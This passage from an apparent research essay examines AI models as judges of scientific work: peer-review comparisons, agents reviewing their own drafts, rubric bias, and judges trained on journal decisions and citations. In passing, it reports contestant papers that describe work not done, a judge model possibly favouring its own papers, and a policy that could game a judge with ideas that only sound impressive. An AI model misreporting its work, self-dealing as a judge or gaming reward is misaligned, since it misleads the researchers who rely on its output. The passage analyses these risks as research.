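Former editors of major journals separately compared a sample of the reviews without knowing which a model had written, and preferred the AI reviews too. This is better evidence, because the editors had spent years deciding which reviews were useful and don't share a language model's habits. It covers fewer reviews, though, and people can also mistake fluency for insight.

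One critic objected that the judges compared the reviews without the articles in front of them. If so, they could tell whether a review looked careful and specific, but not whether it had found the most important problem. The critic also argued that a good human reviewer raises only the few faults that should decide what happens to the paper. Scoring reviews against a list of topics favours the more exhaustive reviewer, which will usually be the model. Rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style addresses the worry about prose but not this bias, because a rewritten review still makes the same few points.

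Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite one in which human reviewers of 119 articles for the medical journal *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In another, two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human ones on five of seven criteria. King and Worthington themselves did not measure whether following the AI's advice improved authors' papers.

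### Finding faults and weighing them

Writing a useful review and ranking work correctly are different abilities. Suppose one paper has a dozen small faults, such as unclear charts and missing references, and another has a single fault, a comparison group that makes its main result meaningless. A reviewer could find all 13 faults and help both authors, but still rank the papers wrongly by treating every fault as equally serious. The Harvard service had told its reviewers to concentrate on helping the author and not on whether the paper met a journal's standard, so King and Worthington's results are about the ability to write useful reviews.

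R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment in which academics gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 six days to work on the central question of an unpublished paper. That paper's authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They scored one 2 out of 6 and another 1 out of 6, both rejections.

The agents had also sought reviews of their drafts from a copy of the same model and from several automated reviewing tools. These reviews identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but their verdicts were too lenient. Over ten rounds of revision on one paper, the agent's reviews of its own work were mostly "weak reject", whereas the experts rejected the paper outright. When the tools' verdicts differed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient tool, which had recommended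 accepting early drafts. They also continued unpromising lines of research that the reviews had criticised. This evidence comes from only two papers, and the experts were judging a rival attempt at their own question, which may have made them harsher.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran a larger test with GPT-6 Astra as the judge. Scientists from US national laboratories set 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry, and nine models attempted each one. According to Inc. Russia, scientists who checked the judge's verdicts agreed with all of those on the direction of the research, but with only about two-thirds of those on its scientific quality.

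The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine contestants. It found 21 of the 135 papers free of scientific integrity violations, such as describing work that the contestant hadn't done. Eleven of the 21 were its own, six came from another OpenAI model and four from Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra may have been the most careful contestant, but a judge that favored its own work would produce the same pattern.

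Reinforcement learning depends on the judge's verdict, but a model that reviews well and ranks badly could still help to train a judge if somebody else supplied the ranking. Ye and Benton's proxy judges learned more from an expert's comments than from its scores.

### When judges prefer machine writing

In September 2026, Meta published a study in which language models compared experts' writing with their own. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) explains the method. The researchers removed a section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. A judge model then compared the replacement with the original in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as writer and as judge. Depending on which model wrote and which judged, the judge preferred the replacement in 63.5% to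 84.6% of comparisons.

Adding a rubric made this worse. When GPT-5.6 wrote grading criteria for each section in the usual way, the model's version scored higher than the human version every time. The criteria tended to reward breadth and smooth prose, and they penalised the human authors for things they had left out on purpose. An introduction that tries to mention everything in the paper will score well on such a rubric, but experienced authors avoid writing introductions like that.

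Meta's remedy was to fit the rubrics to expert writing.

1. The researchers collect passages by experts and have a model write alternatives to them.
2. A model writes rubrics for grading the passages, following a set of general instructions.
3. The researchers revise those instructions until the resulting rubrics score the experts' passages higher than the model's.
4. They train a writer against the new rubrics, then repeat the process to find weaknesses in the improved writer.

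In a preliminary check on sections from 13 papers, the human passages started 4.2 points behind on the papers held out for validation and were 2.76 points ahead after seven rounds of revision. Meta then trained Qwen3.5-27B against rubrics of this kind. On the least favourable of three rubrics, its best version scored 9.60 for sections of papers, on a scale where the human originals score 10. On Wikipedia articles, the model improved only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 reached 7.9 without this training.

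The human check consisted of only 38 comparisons. The researchers compared sections written for their own papers and preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times out of 18. For stories, readers preferred the trained model 19 times out of 20. This is good evidence that the training improved the model's writing, but it doesn't establish that people prefer the experts' originals to the models' replacements, because every comparison was between two models.

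Meta's method assumes that the experts' sections are better than the AI's. When an AI judge preferred the AI text, Meta concluded that the judge was wrong. King and Worthington got a similar result and concluded that the AI text was better. Both could be right, since reviewing a paper and writing one are different tasks, but an AI judge's preference can't settle the question in either case. King and Worthington also asked former editors. If the experts' sections weren't better, Meta's rubrics would reward signs of human authorship instead of quality, and the scores out of 10 would look just as good.

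The research group Epoch AI has tested models on work that its own staff do and know how to judge. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) grade models on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, using the standards they apply to colleagues. The two leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A follow-up, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard for an employee. These tests measure how well models do the work, which is only indirect evidence of how well they judge it. But the judges in Krumdick and colleagues' experiments did badly on questions they couldn't answer themselves, so a model that falls short of Epoch's standard may also have trouble recognising work that meets it.

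### Learning from journals and citations

A developer can train a judge on verdicts that academia has already recorded instead of asking experts for new ones. Journals decide which papers to publish, and researchers decide which papers to cite. Both kinds of decision leave large public records.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used publication decisions to test judges. They turned recent articles into short pitches that gave the research question and the theory behind it but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. The judge had to say which of four tiers of journal, from "exceptional" to "limited", had published the article. In management research, they tested people as well as models on 120 pitches. The human experts were 48 journal editors and editorial board members.

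| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Average of 11 leading models (March 2026) | 31.1% |
| Average individual expert | 36.2% |
| Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before choosing | 40.3% |
| Majority vote of the experts, excluding ties | 41.6% |
| Four models fine-tuned on past publication decisions | 55.0–59.2% |

The best result came from a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 4,479 pitches labelled with the tier of the journal that published them. In seven other social sciences, the best fine-tuned model for each field got between 55.0% and 85.5% right. GPT-5.5, which Gong and colleagues tested later, got only 27.1% right in management.

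The leading models did badly partly because they didn't spread their ratings properly across the tiers. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the 11 models never chose the lowest one. Gong and colleagues link this leniency to training on human preferences, which rewards agreeable answers. A capable judge must both recognise weak work and mark it down, because failing at either step makes the reward equally misleading.

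When the researchers showed models two research pitches and asked which was better, three of the leading models got between 74.0% and 78.7% right. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 got 84.3%, up from 76.0% before fine-tuning. So the leading models could often rank the pitches correctly even though they couldn't sort them into tiers. That makes them more promising as judges for reinforcement learning than you would expect from the 31.1%, since GRPO depends only on how outputs for the same prompt compare with each other.

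These scores are also far above what the same companies' models score on TASTE, though both tests ask the judge to choose between two research ideas. One likely reason is that the pitches in Gong and colleagues' test vary more in quality. They came from journals that the field ranks far apart, while a single model wrote all of TASTE's proposals. Training is more like TASTE, because one policy writes all the outputs that the judge compares.

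An editor normally reads the whole paper, and a journal may have accepted it for its data or methods, which the pitches left out. The editors in this comparison therefore had to guess the decision from a fraction of the evidence, while the fine-tuned models had seen thousands of examples with known outcomes. The result shows that a model can learn to do this prediction task better than editors who haven't practiced it, but not that the model would make a better editor.

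Direct fine-tuning also beat reasoning here, whereas judges that reasoned were harder to exploit in Liu and colleagues' experiments. One explanation is that editors can't fully put their standards into words, so a model learns more from examples of their decisions than from reasoning toward a verdict. The drawback is that the model outputs only a label, with no reasoning for a person to check.

The fine-tuned models' confidence was a useful indicator of whether their verdicts were right. Across the eight fields, the most confident tenth of verdicts were 94.6% accurate on average. A journal or a developer could accept those verdicts and send the rest to a person.

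*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge to predict which of two papers has more citations. It used 2.1 million papers to make 720,341 pairs, each with two papers from the same field and year, one of which had many more citations. The judge reads both titles and abstracts and reasons about them before choosing. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model. On papers from 2025, after the period covered by the training data, the Qwen judge's accuracy was 83.1%.

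Tong and colleagues then used their judge to train another model to propose research ideas. For each existing paper, the policy writes a group of $G$ follow-up ideas, and the judge compares every pair. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(o_i, o_j)$$

where $s(o_i, o_j)$ is 1 if idea $i$ beats idea $j$ and 0 otherwise. With four ideas, there are six comparisons. If one idea beats all the others, the next beats two and the third beats one, the rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

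The average reward is always one half, however good the ideas are, so the judge never has to decide how good an idea is in absolute terms, something Gong and colleagues' results suggest models do badly. But four equally good ideas will usually still get different rewards, and the policy then learns from noise in the judge's decisions.

The trained policy's ideas beat the original model's more than half the time. This result also came from judges comparing written ideas, because research that hasn't been done has no citations to count.

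### Do the records measure quality?

Gong and colleagues call a journal's tier a proxy for how a field evaluates work, not a measure of true quality. They are more critical of citations, which build up over years and depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. A paper can also collect citations because it is useful to many people, its topic is fashionable, or others are writing to correct it.

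Publication decisions also have faults. Gong and colleagues cite a review of 48 studies in which peer reviewers agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. They argue that a field's publication record is more consistent than its individual reviewers because it pools thousands of decisions. But pooling doesn't remove a bias that most editors share. If journals in a field favour surprising results over careful ones, a judge trained on their decisions will learn to do the same.

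Standards also change. A model that Gong and colleagues trained on decisions from 2015 to 2020 got 46.7% of recent articles right and called about 50% too many of them exceptional. A model trained on newer decisions got 58.3% right. Some of what the models learned was shallow. When the researchers shortened the pitches to brief statements of the idea, the accuracy of the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but that of the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%.

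Training a policy against such a judge makes these weaknesses more serious. The abstracts in Tong and colleagues' data described finished work, so a result usually supported any strong claim. A model proposing new research can promise any result in any popular field, and the judge is given only the title and abstract. A judge that is 83% accurate on real papers could therefore reward ideas that only sound like highly cited papers. To test this, researchers would have to carry out samples of the judge's high-ranked and low-ranked ideas, without knowing which were which, and check whether the high-ranked ideas produced better results.
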